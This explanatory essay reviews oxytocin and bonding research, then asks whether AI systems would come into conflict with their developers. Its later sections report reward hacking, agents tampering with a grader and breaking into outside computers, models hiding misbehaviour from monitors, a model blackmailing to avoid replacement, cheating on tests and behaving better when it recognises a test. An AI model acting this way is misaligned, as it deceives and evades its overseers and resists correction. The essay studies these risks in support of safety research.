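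Oxytocin may therefore be necessary for normal bonding in ordinary voles, even though voles born without its receptor can still bond. Some reviews still make stronger claims. *The neurobiological effects of childhood maltreatment on brain structure, function, and attachment* (2024) calls oxytocin critical for bonds between mothers and infants and between mates, and *Interactive impacts of social deprivation and intranasal oxytocin administration* (2026) calls oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens essential for partner preference. If these claims mean that no bond can form without oxytocin signalling through its receptor, bonding in voles born without the receptor contradicts them.

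Whether animals need the oxytocin receptor also varies between species and behaviours. Mouse mothers need it to feed their pups, while vole mothers can feed theirs without it, though less well. A result about vole mates therefore may not apply to human daughters.

### Hormone levels and genes in people

Researchers cannot remove a receptor from people, so they mostly measure hormones and look for correlations. The Israeli psychologist Ruth Feldman has studied synchrony, the way a parent and infant match each other's gaze, voice and touch from moment to moment. In 2010, she and her colleagues measured oxytocin in 112 mothers and fathers before and after they played with their four- to six-month-old infants. Oxytocin rose in mothers who gave their babies a lot of affectionate touch and in fathers who played with them in a stimulating way, but not in the other parents.

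In brain-scan studies that Zhang reviews, mothers in closer synchrony with their infants had stronger connections between reward regions, and mothers with more oxytocin in their blood had more activity in the nucleus accumbens when they saw or heard their own infant. These correlations don't show whether oxytocin makes parents affectionate or affectionate contact releases oxytocin, but the animal experiments suggest that both happen.

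Oxytocin is difficult to measure. Some laboratories remove other substances from a blood sample before testing it, and those that don't can get readings many times higher. Researchers can also infer little about oxytocin in the brain from resting blood levels. Two studies that both report "high oxytocin" may therefore not have measured the same thing.

Genetic evidence has been disappointing. In 2008, Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and Marinus van IJzendoorn linked a common variant of the oxytocin receptor gene to how sensitively mothers responded to their toddlers. Six years later, they combined 82 studies of this variant and another, covering several kinds of social behaviour and health, and found no overall effect of either. A single variant could still have a small effect on parenting that such a broad analysis would miss.

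### Nasal sprays

Nasal sprays seemed to let researchers test whether oxytocin changes behavior. In a 2005 experiment, men who had inhaled oxytocin trusted a stranger with more money than men who had inhaled a placebo. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 677 people and a plan they had published in advance, and found no overall effect on trust. Researchers also disagree about how much of a spray reaches the brain.

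Oxytocin trials using pictures of children have had mixed results. *Preliminary data on oxytocin modulation of neural reactivity in women* gave 22 women oxytocin and a placebo on different occasions. The effect depended on how much childhood emotional neglect the women reported. In those who reported more, oxytocin increased the response of emotional regions of the brain to positive and neutral pictures. These findings are preliminary. In *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, the hormone lowered the brain's response in young women without children.

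Even a reliable effect in these trials would be weak evidence about family bonds, since the women were looking at other people's children. *Neural basis of attachment-caregiving systems interaction* (Lenzi, Trentini and colleagues, 2015) reviews more relevant studies, which compare women's responses to infants with the women's descriptions of their own childhood attachments. Activity in emotional and prefrontal brain regions varied with the type of attachment. The same method would suit studies of grown children looking at their parents.

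### Scans of people who care for their parents

Very little research has examined the brains or hormones of people who look after their parents. The most detailed study is Zhang's undergraduate thesis, which was not peer reviewed. It scanned 20 people under heavy strain from caring for a relative with dementia. Thirteen cared for a parent, five for a spouse and two for a grandparent, and the results combine all three groups.

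The carers saw photographs of the person they cared for, an unknown patient, and a friend or relative of similar age whom they were not caring for. Photographs of the person they cared for produced more activity than those of the unknown patient in brain regions linked to empathy and reward. Most of these regions also respond when parents see their children. Zhang concludes that caring for an adult uses the same network as parental care.

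But people know their mothers better than they do strangers, and familiarity could explain much of this. When Zhang compared the person cared for with the familiar friend, a whole-brain search at the usual statistical threshold found only slight activity in a hearing area. A search limited to preselected regions still found differences in several of them, including the nucleus accumbens.

The task may also have affected the results. The carers had to press a button whenever they saw the person they cared for, as a check that they were paying attention. With a looser statistical threshold, the comparison with the friend showed activity in regions that control movement and register touch, but pressing a button would produce that activity whatever the carers felt. The carers were also told to try to share the emotions of everyone they saw, so the scans may not show how they respond without that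 instruction.

Activity in reward regions does not necessarily mean pleasure or affection either. Carers who were more stressed, burdened or depressed responded more in the caregiving network, including in the accumbens, which was the opposite of what Zhang expected. A photograph of a mother with dementia may hold her daughter's attention because the daughter loves her, is worried about her, or both.

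Zhang also compared the carers with 20 grandmothers who had looked at pictures of their grandchildren. Parts of the reward circuit responded more strongly in the grandmothers, which would fit the idea that the caregiving system responds more readily to the young than to the old. However, the thesis describes the comparison inconsistently. According to one passage, Zhang subtracted the response to a stranger for the grandmothers but the response to a friend for the carers, which could exaggerate the difference.

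Other studies of carers add little. *Grief, Mindfulness and Neural Predictors of Improvement in Family Dementia Caregivers* scanned 17 carers and also found more brain activity when they saw their relative than a stranger, but its subject was grief. *Caregiver Stress and Empathy* (Mirajkar, Warren and Beadle, 2021) compared 19 people who cared for older adults with 24 who did not. Carers whose level of cortisol, a stress hormone, fell more in a situation that called for empathy also behaved more helpfully. The carers were 67 on average, so many may have been looking after a spouse rather than a parent.

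*Evaluation of a Photo Captioning Cognitive Empathy Intervention for Dementia Caregivers* (Rilling, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether carers could learn to better understand the point of view of the person with dementia by taking photographs of daily life with them. Emory University (2024) announced a larger study of empathy training that will scan carers before and after the training and take blood to measure inflammation and immune function. The announcement does not mention oxytocin. Both studies aim to improve carers' health and were not designed to discover why people care for their parents.

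### Whether filial care shares this machinery

The animal evidence makes it plausible that one set of hormones and circuits contributes to several family bonds. Oxytocin affects how rodent mothers treat their pups, how pups seek their mothers and how voles treat their mates. A grown child's bond with a parent very likely uses some of the same hormones and circuits. The brain scans are weaker evidence, because the regions they identify also respond to money, pain and many other things that matter to people.

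If different kinds of bond depend on the same biology, that could help explain why selection did not remove the bond with parents once children had grown up. Vole mothers without the oxytocin receptor raise fewer and lighter pups, so selection should preserve the receptor even if it also leads grown children to care for old parents in ways that lower their own fitness. But voles without the receptor had nearly normal bonds with mates after a week, while their friendships were less stable. If bonds can vary separately, selection may have been able to weaken one without much harming the others.

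Nobody has shown that humans have a mechanism specifically for filial care. Evidence for one would be a hormone, receptor or pattern of brain activity that affects how people treat their parents but not how they treat their partners or children. Studies of mice and voles are unlikely to provide this evidence, since these animals are not known to nurse aged parents. Researchers could instead scan people who care for an ill parent while they look at that parent, their partner, their child and an equally familiar friend who is also ill. They could then record how many hours of care each person gives the parent over the following years, and test whether the brain's response to the parent predicts those hours better than its general response to ill people.

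## Would an AI without reproductive interests escape the conflict?

Parent–offspring conflict arises from natural selection acting on relatives, but AI systems have no genes. Developers train them with a program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well on some measure. Several scientists have concluded that such a system would have no reason to turn against the people who made it.

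### The optimistic argument

Trivers's conflict comes from unequal genetic relatedness, which doesn't apply to something without genes. A chatbot has no future siblings whose reproduction counts for less than its own, and no offspring that could inherit a habit of demanding too much.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument about power in *Scientific American* in 2019. Their article, "Don't Fear the Terminator," argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history. Intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't supply them. The survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. LeCun and Zador cite female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent but have no clear dominance hierarchy, as evidence that intelligence and dominance can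 be separate.

LeCun is still an optimist, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. His confidence also depends on good design. LeCun wants developers to build systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within strict guardrails such as subservience to humans, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

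Heylighen makes this argument more fully in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). An organism dies if it stops feeding and repairing itself, so selection has given it internal signals that steer it away from danger, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. A language model learns to produce text by predicting words and does nothing to keep itself running. If the power failed, it would stop until the data centre's staff restarted it. People keep the AI systems they find useful, so Heylighen expects these systems to become submissive rather than domineering. He adds that language models absorb human values from their training text.

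Developers can also discard a system they find too demanding and train another. A mother has no comparable control, because she can't choose which genes her child inherits, and selection can favour demanding children whatever she would prefer.

### What a conflict requires

If this is right, AI systems would escape the particular conflict that Trivers described. They would escape conflict altogether only if reproduction were the sole source of different objectives, and it isn't. A builder who charges by the hour gains when a job takes longer, and his client loses, though they are not relatives. (An AI system's "objective" here means whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not it feels or wants anything.)

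Trivers's arithmetic doesn't depend on genes. In the earlier example, where *x* units of investment had a benefit of 10 ln(1 + *x*) and a cost of *x*, a party that counts a share *w* of the cost does best when *x* = 10/*w* − 1. That is 9 units for the parent, whose *w* is 1, and 19 for the offspring, whose *w* is 1/2. The offspring's *w* is its relatedness, but the formula gives the same answer for any party with the same *w*, whatever the reason for it.

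Suppose *x* is the number of hours of computing time an AI system spends on a report, and the score used in training counts only half the cost of that time. Training will then favour a system that spends 19 hours when the developer would prefer 9.

This difference matters only if the system can influence how much time it gets. If the developer always stops the machine after 9 hours, the system's objective makes no difference. But if the developer relies on the system's own estimate of how long the work will take, training may favour exaggerated estimates, much as selection favours babies who cry more than their hunger warrants.

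A conflict therefore needs two parties with different objectives, and at least one party must be able to influence what the other gives. Reproduction is one reason *w* might differ from 1. That reason does not apply to an AI system without reproductive interests, but the developer still has to make *w* equal 1 by some other means.

### Training that rewards the wrong thing

Training is a kind of selection. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes gradient descent, the method that adjusts a system's weights to improve its score, as the most salient selection pressure shaping today's most powerful AI systems. The resulting system is good at whatever the score measures, which may differ from what its developers want.

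Heylighen accepts that reward hacking happens, where a system finds a way to raise its score without achieving the intended goal, and he compares it to schools that teach to the test. The submissiveness he predicts can itself cause harm. Users like a chatbot that agrees with them, and Heylighen reports that chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions to the point of psychosis or suicide. A developer who wants users to be safe and well informed has a different objective from a system that training has shaped to please them.

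*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a larger failure. In a 2026 test of capabilities at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, roughly 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

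The agents had no offspring to favour, yet their behaviour was far from what a developer would want. But the incident doesn't show that they had a lasting interest opposed to OpenAI's. Much of what they did concerned the scoring of one test, and they might have behaved quite differently with no score to gain.

Developers can also correct a badly chosen reward. Selection recreates parent–offspring conflict in every generation, because a gene for taking slightly more from parents can spread whenever it arises. No such force restores a faulty reward once developers have replaced it.

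This difference between the two cases is important, but it helps only when developers can see the fault. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

### Survival and control as means to other goals

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects conflict even if developers choose an AI system's goal well. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his prediction that smart AI systems will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Neither subgoal has to come from evolution. A system can't complete its task if it is switched off, and it can usually complete the task better with more resources. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence.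 Hinton's proposed remedy is to give AI systems something like maternal instincts.

An AI without reproductive interests would still have a dispute with its developer much like the one over weaning. The developer wants to be able to choose when to stop the system, but its task may go better if it keeps running.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites mathematical work that found keeping options open tends to be the best strategy for a wide range of objectives. For example, suppose a system can either allow itself to be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of nine others. If its objective ranks these ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome will require staying on nine times out of ten. But developers do not choose objectives at random, so this calculation is only weak evidence about the objectives that training produces.

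The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a stronger objection in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (Human Progress). No chess program resists being switched off just before it wins, because its goal applies only within the game. Developers can similarly limit an AI system's goals so that it pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Shutting down such a system would not defeat its goal, so it would have no reason to resist.

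If training reliably produced goals of this kind, Hinton's prediction would fail. But Boudry is describing what developers should aim for, and reward hacking shows that they don't always achieve it. The goals of a system that has to overcome obstacles for weeks may also be harder to limit than those of a chess program.

The evidence that existing systems try to survive is weak. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a test from which Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." The researchers had instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying it was being shut down because the company no longer shared this aim, and information on how it might copy itself to a new server. Copying itself was an obvious way to follow its instructions, so the test is poor evidence that the chatbot would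 try to survive without such a prompt.

Boudry gives a similar explanation of a simulation in which the chatbot Claude blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace it. He thinks Claude was continuing a story whose details all pointed to blackmail. He still considers the result a reason not to give such systems unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, since blackmail does the same damage even if it began as role-play.

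Arepo (2026) suggests in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the concept may be too vague to have made any real predictions. That may be true of some versions, but a narrower claim is clear enough to test. Researchers could give a system a long task without mentioning survival, provide a harmless way to avoid being stopped, and see how often the system uses it.

### Competition that selects among AI systems

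Even if no AI system starts out with survival as a goal, competition could favour systems that behave as if they had one. Dan Hendrycks, who studies the risks of AI, made this argument in a 2023 paper and presented an evolutionary case for a general audience in Time magazine that year (*Survival of the Fittest*). He argued that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, because they vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. He expected companies and governments to adopt whichever systems helped them beat their rivals, and expected those systems to be deceptive and to seek power.

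Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so these systems resemble domestic animals more than wild ones. Competition between companies need not make their products more dangerous. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it.

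Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and hard to switch off if the systems copied themselves without human supervision. They compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral.

Human control changes what selection favours, but people can select only for traits they can detect. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI system might pretend to be docile while people were choosing which systems to keep. They answer that a system would have to be selfish already to do this, so using such deception to explain how AI would become selfish is nearly circular.

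*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors, while humans decide how much computing power to give each system's descendants. In this model, if misleading the human evaluators earns a system more computing power than its real ability would, selection favours both ability and deception.

Suppose one system's work deserves a score of 8 and receives 8. Another system's work deserves 7 but looks better than it is and receives 10. The second system will have more descendants, even if it has no selfish motive and its flattering style arose by accident.

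Harris suggests that people could reduce this risk by basing the decision on performance in a well-defined computational task instead of human judgement. This would help against flattery, but OpenAI's agents also targeted an automatic grader. His model is also limited because its AI systems cannot communicate with each other or adapt their designs to how people behave.

Lo and Zhao's model gives more reason for hope. AI systems that share weights and computers may all fail at once, and people may choose to restore the ones that have been helpful. Selection can then favour helpfulness, even though helping takes resources that a system could have used to make more copies of itself. Lo and Zhao report a condition analogous to Hamilton's rule, in which the accuracy of people's rewards plays a role similar to that of relatedness.

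In a simplified example, helping people leaves a group of AI systems with 10 fewer copies, and being restored after a failure gives it 30 more. If people restore 80% of helpful groups and 20% of unhelpful ones, helping brings an average gain of 0.6 × 30 = 18 copies, which exceeds the 10 lost. If people can't tell the groups apart, helping brings no gain and the group still loses 10 copies.

In this model, people are in much the same position as the grandmother in the repayment account of filial care. Selection favours helping people because they can give something back, but stops favouring it once AI systems can restore themselves well enough. Lo and Zhao also find that selection may favour giving people some help, but less than they need to survive.

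Stricter control is not a simple solution. Lo and Zhao find that penalties produce real compliance only within a certain range. To see how this could happen, suppose a system gains 6 by complying and 10 by misbehaving. Inspectors catch open misbehaviour nine times in ten, but also mistakenly penalise compliant systems one time in ten. A system can avoid inspection entirely, but doing so reduces its gain by 5.

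| Size of penalty | Complies | Misbehaves openly | Misbehaves and avoids inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | **8.2** | 5.0 |
| 7 | **5.3** | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 4.5 | −3.5 | **5.0** |

Compliance brings the highest return only if the penalty is between 5 and 10. Below that range, systems do best by misbehaving openly, and above it they do best by avoiding inspection. More accurate inspection would widen the range.

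These models show what selection would do under their assumptions, but they don't show that existing AI systems are evolving this way. As long as people control which systems get copied, the comparison with domestic animals is a good reason to doubt that selfishness will evolve by default. The comparison is less reassuring about faults that evaluators can't see.

### Whether identical copies would agree

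Trivers's zone of conflict runs from *r* to 1, so it disappears when *r* is 1. If all of a mother's young were genetically identical, the weaning time that was best for each of them would also be best for her.

AI systems can be identical in a similar sense, because developers can run many copies with the same weights. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026.

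Copies of an AI with identical weights will not necessarily agree. If one chess program plays both sides of a game, the two copies are completely opposed, because both follow the rule "win this game" and only one can win. Likewise, two copies of an assistant could bargain against each other on behalf of a buyer and a seller.

Genetically identical siblings have the same evolutionary interests because a gene spreads equally well through either sibling's offspring. Copies of an AI have a common interest only if they are all trying to achieve the same result, such as proving a theorem, rather than each trying to raise its own score. Even then, copies that have read different documents may disagree about how to achieve that result.

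Selection could make copies of an AI more cooperative. Suppose a company keeps or discards a set of weights according to how well all the copies perform together. A copy that gives up 2 points so that another gains 3 then makes the company more likely to keep those weights, as Hamilton's rule predicts when *r* is 1.

But AI copies that agree with one another may still disagree with people. Identical offspring agree with their mother because her success, like theirs, depends on how many of her offspring survive and reproduce. AI copies and their developers share no such measure of success unless training provides one.

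If the training score counted only half the cost of computing time, every copy of the AI would favour spending 19 hours on the report. If a developer used one copy to check another's request for time, the checker would probably approve it. A girl may tell her mother when her brother takes too much, because full siblings have partly separate interests. Copies with a shared objective would have no such reason to report each other, and they would all share any fault left by training.

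## Could an AI have a motive that works like filial attachment?

AI systems have no reproductive interests to set them against their makers, but they also lack the history that leads people to care for their parents. A grown son can easily overpower or cheat a frail father. On the attachment account, one reason he doesn't is the bond he formed with his father as a small, helpless child. An AI system has had no such infancy, so if it became more powerful than its makers, nothing in its past would have prepared it to look after them.

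This is a good reason not to expect an AI to become attached to people by default. Whether developers could give it an equivalent motive depends on what the human bond does:

- It has a particular person as its object, so a daughter looks after her own mother and not whichever old woman lives nearest.
- It makes the prospect of losing that person distressing.
- It can last after the child has become the stronger of the two.
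- It resists deliberate removal. A man who is tired of worrying about his father can't simply decide to stop, and he might refuse a pill that would stop it for him.

### Whether the substrate matters

Optimists reply that what a motive does matters more than what it is made of. If training made an AI system protect people reliably, those people would be as safe as if hormones had produced the same behaviour. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, much of which describes people caring for each other. Developers then train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, and can reward caring behaviour at that stage.

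The philosopher Paul Thagard disagrees, arguing that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have (Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). Boran adds that a machine can at best simulate caring, and that the simulation doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when incentives change.

Prairie voles born without the oxytocin receptor still bond with their mates, so a bond can survive losing one part of its usual chemistry, although these voles still have the rest of a vole's brain. Her point about incentives is stronger. A system that only imitates care might stop when imitation is no longer rewarded. To judge that risk, researchers have to examine what happens inside the system as well as what it writes.

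### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived a characteristic pattern of internal activity for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character felt the emotion but the story never named it, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting pattern is called a vector.

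The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user claimed to have taken 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user claimed 1,000, although the messages differed by only one digit. The "loving" vector became more active as the model began its reply in all eight conversations designed to separate the user's emotion from the model's, including one in which the user had just called the model's last answer useless.

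To find out whether the patterns affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model was running, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. In seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was strongly suppressed and about 70% when it was strongly boosted. With "desperate" boosted, the model sometimes cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

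The result for "loving" is the most relevant to care. One user claimed their paintings predicted the future and said they were afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely disagreed and suggested a way to test the belief. With "loving" boosted, it told the user they might be painting with extraordinary intuition and called this a gift. More generally, boosting the pattern made the model more likely to flatter users, and suppressing it made it harsher. The pattern seems to produce affectionate language more reliably than concern for what is good for someone.

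Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, but they argue that the patterns matter even if the model is only playing a character. The model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the model does.

### Why these patterns are not yet a bond

The patterns are not specific to any one person, since the model uses the same ones for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. It does distinguish the current speaker's emotions from the other party's, but in the same way for any two speakers. This may be an advantage, because an AI attached to its developers as a daughter is to her mother might favour them over everyone else. General compassion would be more useful than attachment for most people's safety.

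Sofroniew and colleagues did not test how the model responds to the prospect of losing someone. The pattern for "sad" became active when a user wrote that their dog had died, but that was the user's loss. In the blackmail test, "desperate" became more active as the assistant itself faced restrictions. Distress may not be a part of the bond worth copying, because an AI that became desperate whenever someone was in danger might use extreme means to save them.

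Human emotions usually last for some time, and a bond lasts much longer. The model's patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting signal of a character's emotional state by training a program to identify emotions. It scored well above chance on test dialogues, but the passages from ordinary documents that it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. A lasting state could exist in a form they missed. The model can also use earlier parts of a conversation to activate the same emotion again, which might have much the same effect within that conversation.

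Nobody can yet test whether a caring motive would last after an AI had gained power over people, and tests that imitate this situation may mislead. One problem is that a system may behave better when it recognises a test. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, at a talk in Tenerife in October 2026, called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests. In the blackmail experiment, the final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone, so the researchers had to use an earlier version.

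The patterns are also easy to alter from outside. A small adjustment more than tripled the rate of blackmail, and developers can change the whole model by retraining it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests including training text that shows calm under pressure and warmth with appropriate boundaries. It also warns that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to hide them. These proposals might improve conduct, but a durable bond would have to keep directing the system towards someone's welfare over months or years, even when other goals conflicted with it.

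### Hinton's proposal for AI mothers

Hinton wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. According to Rogelberg, Hinton proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 and said that a mother controlled by her baby is our only model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

Hinton assigns the roles of parent and child by ability, which makes the AI the parent. Developers could also be seen as the parents, since they make AI systems. Making the AI the parent gives Hinton a stronger human motive to copy, because selection has favoured care for children much more consistently than care for parents.

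Hinton has since repeated and extended the idea. In Toronto in 2026, BetaKit reports, he said that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves, and that only such systems could protect people from rogue ones. In an interview published on 19 October 2026, he said that developers should make AI systems "so they really care about us". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026), which quotes the interview, adds that researchers have no reliable way to ensure this.

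In Toronto, Hinton called his proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He had already admitted at the Las Vegas conference that he didn't know how to implement it, according to *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI; They're Ready for Testing* (2026), a press release from the company Zenodelic.ai.

The company says it has the answer, a "Maternal Care Architecture" by the researcher Sean Webb. The design gives a language model a representation of itself and attaches human welfare and user safety to that representation at the highest priority, above the system's own continued existence. The press release proposes comparing a modified model with an unmodified one for deception and resistance to self-modification, but reports no results. It also cites Anthropic's research as settling the case for emotional processing in AI, a stronger claim than Sofroniew and colleagues make.

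The analogy is incomplete even as a description of mothers. Trivers's theory predicts that a mother will refuse some of what her baby demands. Maternal care also normally prepares a child to live without it, but if AI systems stayed far more capable than people, people would never outgrow their dependence.

### Instinct, gender and who decides

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that there is a maternal instinct to copy. She points out that many women feel no immediate connection with their newborns and that the bond often develops over time. This is a fair criticism of the word "instinct", but it may help Hinton's case. If mothers partly learn to love their children, care doesn't have to be complete from the start, and AI systems can learn too. However, pregnancy and parenthood change the brain a human mother learns with, and an AI would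 need a substitute for those changes.

Boran considers the metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Developers could avoid this by speaking of parents or carers, without changing the technical proposal. She also objects that a few privileged people in a few companies build AI, and argues that governance and accountability would do more good than imagining a selfless machine. Changing the metaphor would not meet this objection, because a caring AI would still reflect its makers' idea of what is good for everyone else.

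Paternalism is a related concern. Boran reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li has publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A mother doesn't ask her baby's permission before putting it to bed, but adults reasonably expect to make their own decisions, including bad ones. Boran also quotes Hinton saying that we need AI mothers because "you can't fire your mother", whereas an assistant can be fired. People who want to be able to correct or replace an AI system could take this as an argument against his plan.

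Filial care is a better model in this respect. A considerate daughter helps her father live as he wishes, even if she would choose differently for him. But adult children sometimes override their parents too, especially when a parent's judgement fails, and a very capable AI might regard all human judgement as failing.

Yann LeCun instead proposes building in the objectives directly, with guardrails such as subservience to humans. Developers would also have to build in a drive to care, so the proposals differ mainly in who decides what counts as help. A subservient system would carry out a harmful request unless another guardrail prevented it, while a maternal system might refuse a harmless one for the user's own good. Hinton doubts that AI systems will remain submissive once they are much smarter than people. Both proposals depend on developers being able to make a system's objectives match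 what they intended.

### Byrnes's artificial social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has worked out in more detail how developers might build social motives into a machine. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that the first learns from experience, while the second is mostly hardwired and supplies goals and rewards. His 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, places the innate drives behind compassion, friendship and spite in the steering subsystem.

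Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers giving two such drives to a future AI that learns much as a brain does. The first, "Sympathy Reward", makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. The second, "Approval Reward", makes it rewarding to think that someone you admire feels good about you. In people, he argues, this drive develops into pride, a self-image and a wish to follow social norms. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

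Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. A powerful system that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. Approval could restrain it, because a system that took pride in respecting people's wishes would not want to do this. But approval is also risky, since a system that wanted admiration above all might deceive people or alter their brains to get it.

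Byrnes distinguishes two ways of acquiring a virtue. A man might become proud of knowing about wine because people he admires value such knowledge, or because he loved wine first and came to admire others who shared his interest. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI. If a system learned honesty by pleasing a particular person, it might find that appearing honest was enough. If it instead disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things, it might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

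The AI would also have to apply these drives to the right beings. If it applied them too narrowly, it could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, and if it applied them too broadly, it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes suggests that programmers identify the AI's concepts of human emotions, let it watch many videos of people, and have it talk with people who react to what it does. They could also choose whose approval the AI wants by using software that recognises individuals in video. He notes that human parents can't control whom their teenagers admire, though such control might help parents who want their children to adopt a duty of care.

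Byrnes's proposal describes a mechanism, which Hinton's does not. But it applies to a kind of AI that nobody has built, and Byrnes admits he has no great plan for controlling such a system's motives, that his preferred route to honesty sounds convoluted, and that he doesn't know how strong sympathy should be relative to the other drives.

### Whether an AI would keep the motive

An AI that could rewrite its own code could remove a motive its developers had given it. In Tenerife, Hinton argued that developers should design the AI not to want to remove it. A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose her maternal instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer without them.

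The reasoning holds if the system's care is strong enough, because the system judges a change to its motives by the motives it has before the change. Suppose it values both its own projects and people's welfare, and removing its care for people would add 10 points to its projects but take 4 points from their welfare. It would keep its care only if it gave a point of welfare more than 2.5 times the weight of a point of its projects. Adding some care to a system with other strong goals may not be enough to make it keep that care.

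A system could also lose the motive by accident if it made a change for another reason and didn't foresee the effect on how it treats people. Byrnes discusses a slower route in which an AI that wants both to increase pleasure and to respect social norms gradually changes the norms until they allow what it wants. He says an AI with enough foresight could notice this pattern and object to it, but he still considers the failure possible.

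If a system protects its motive because losing it would harm people, as Hinton argues, it will also protect a faulty version of that motive. Suppose training produced a system that cared about people's comfort but too little about the truth, as boosting the "loving" pattern seemed to do. The system might resist correction because, by its own standards, the corrected version would care for people less well. Developers need a motive that the system won't remove but that they can still repair. Byrnes says he is struggling with a related "value drift dilemma". Fixing a system's values in advance could preserve mistakes, while letting them develop makes it hard to predict what they will become.

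### How reliable the human model is

Both the pessimistic and the optimistic arguments tend to overstate how dependably grown children care for their parents. A human childhood makes this care possible but doesn't guarantee it. Many older Americans who need help receive none from their children, and some children who do help act out of duty or in return for something.

The power a child gains over a parent is also limited. Even when a mother has severe dementia, neighbours, doctors and relatives may notice if her daughter neglects her, and the law may punish it. The daughter may also expect to need help one day. These restraints work because other people are about as capable as she is, so they might not restrain an AI far more capable than everyone else.

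Byrnes considers whether good conduct depends on some chance of being caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but a very capable AI might know that it could not be caught. He thinks his honesty comes mainly from pride, because he would hate to be caught in a lie even by someone who didn't mind. He also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble through about thirty years of great power in Singapore. One politician is little evidence about AIs, and Lee's power was far from absolute. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

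Human families can't tell us whether care would persist across a gap in ability as large as the one Hinton fears. People's treatment of other species may be a closer comparison, and it isn't encouraging. Hinton remarked in Tenerife that we think we're cleverer than chickens and therefore deny them rights. People do care devotedly for some animals, but mostly for those they have chosen as pets.

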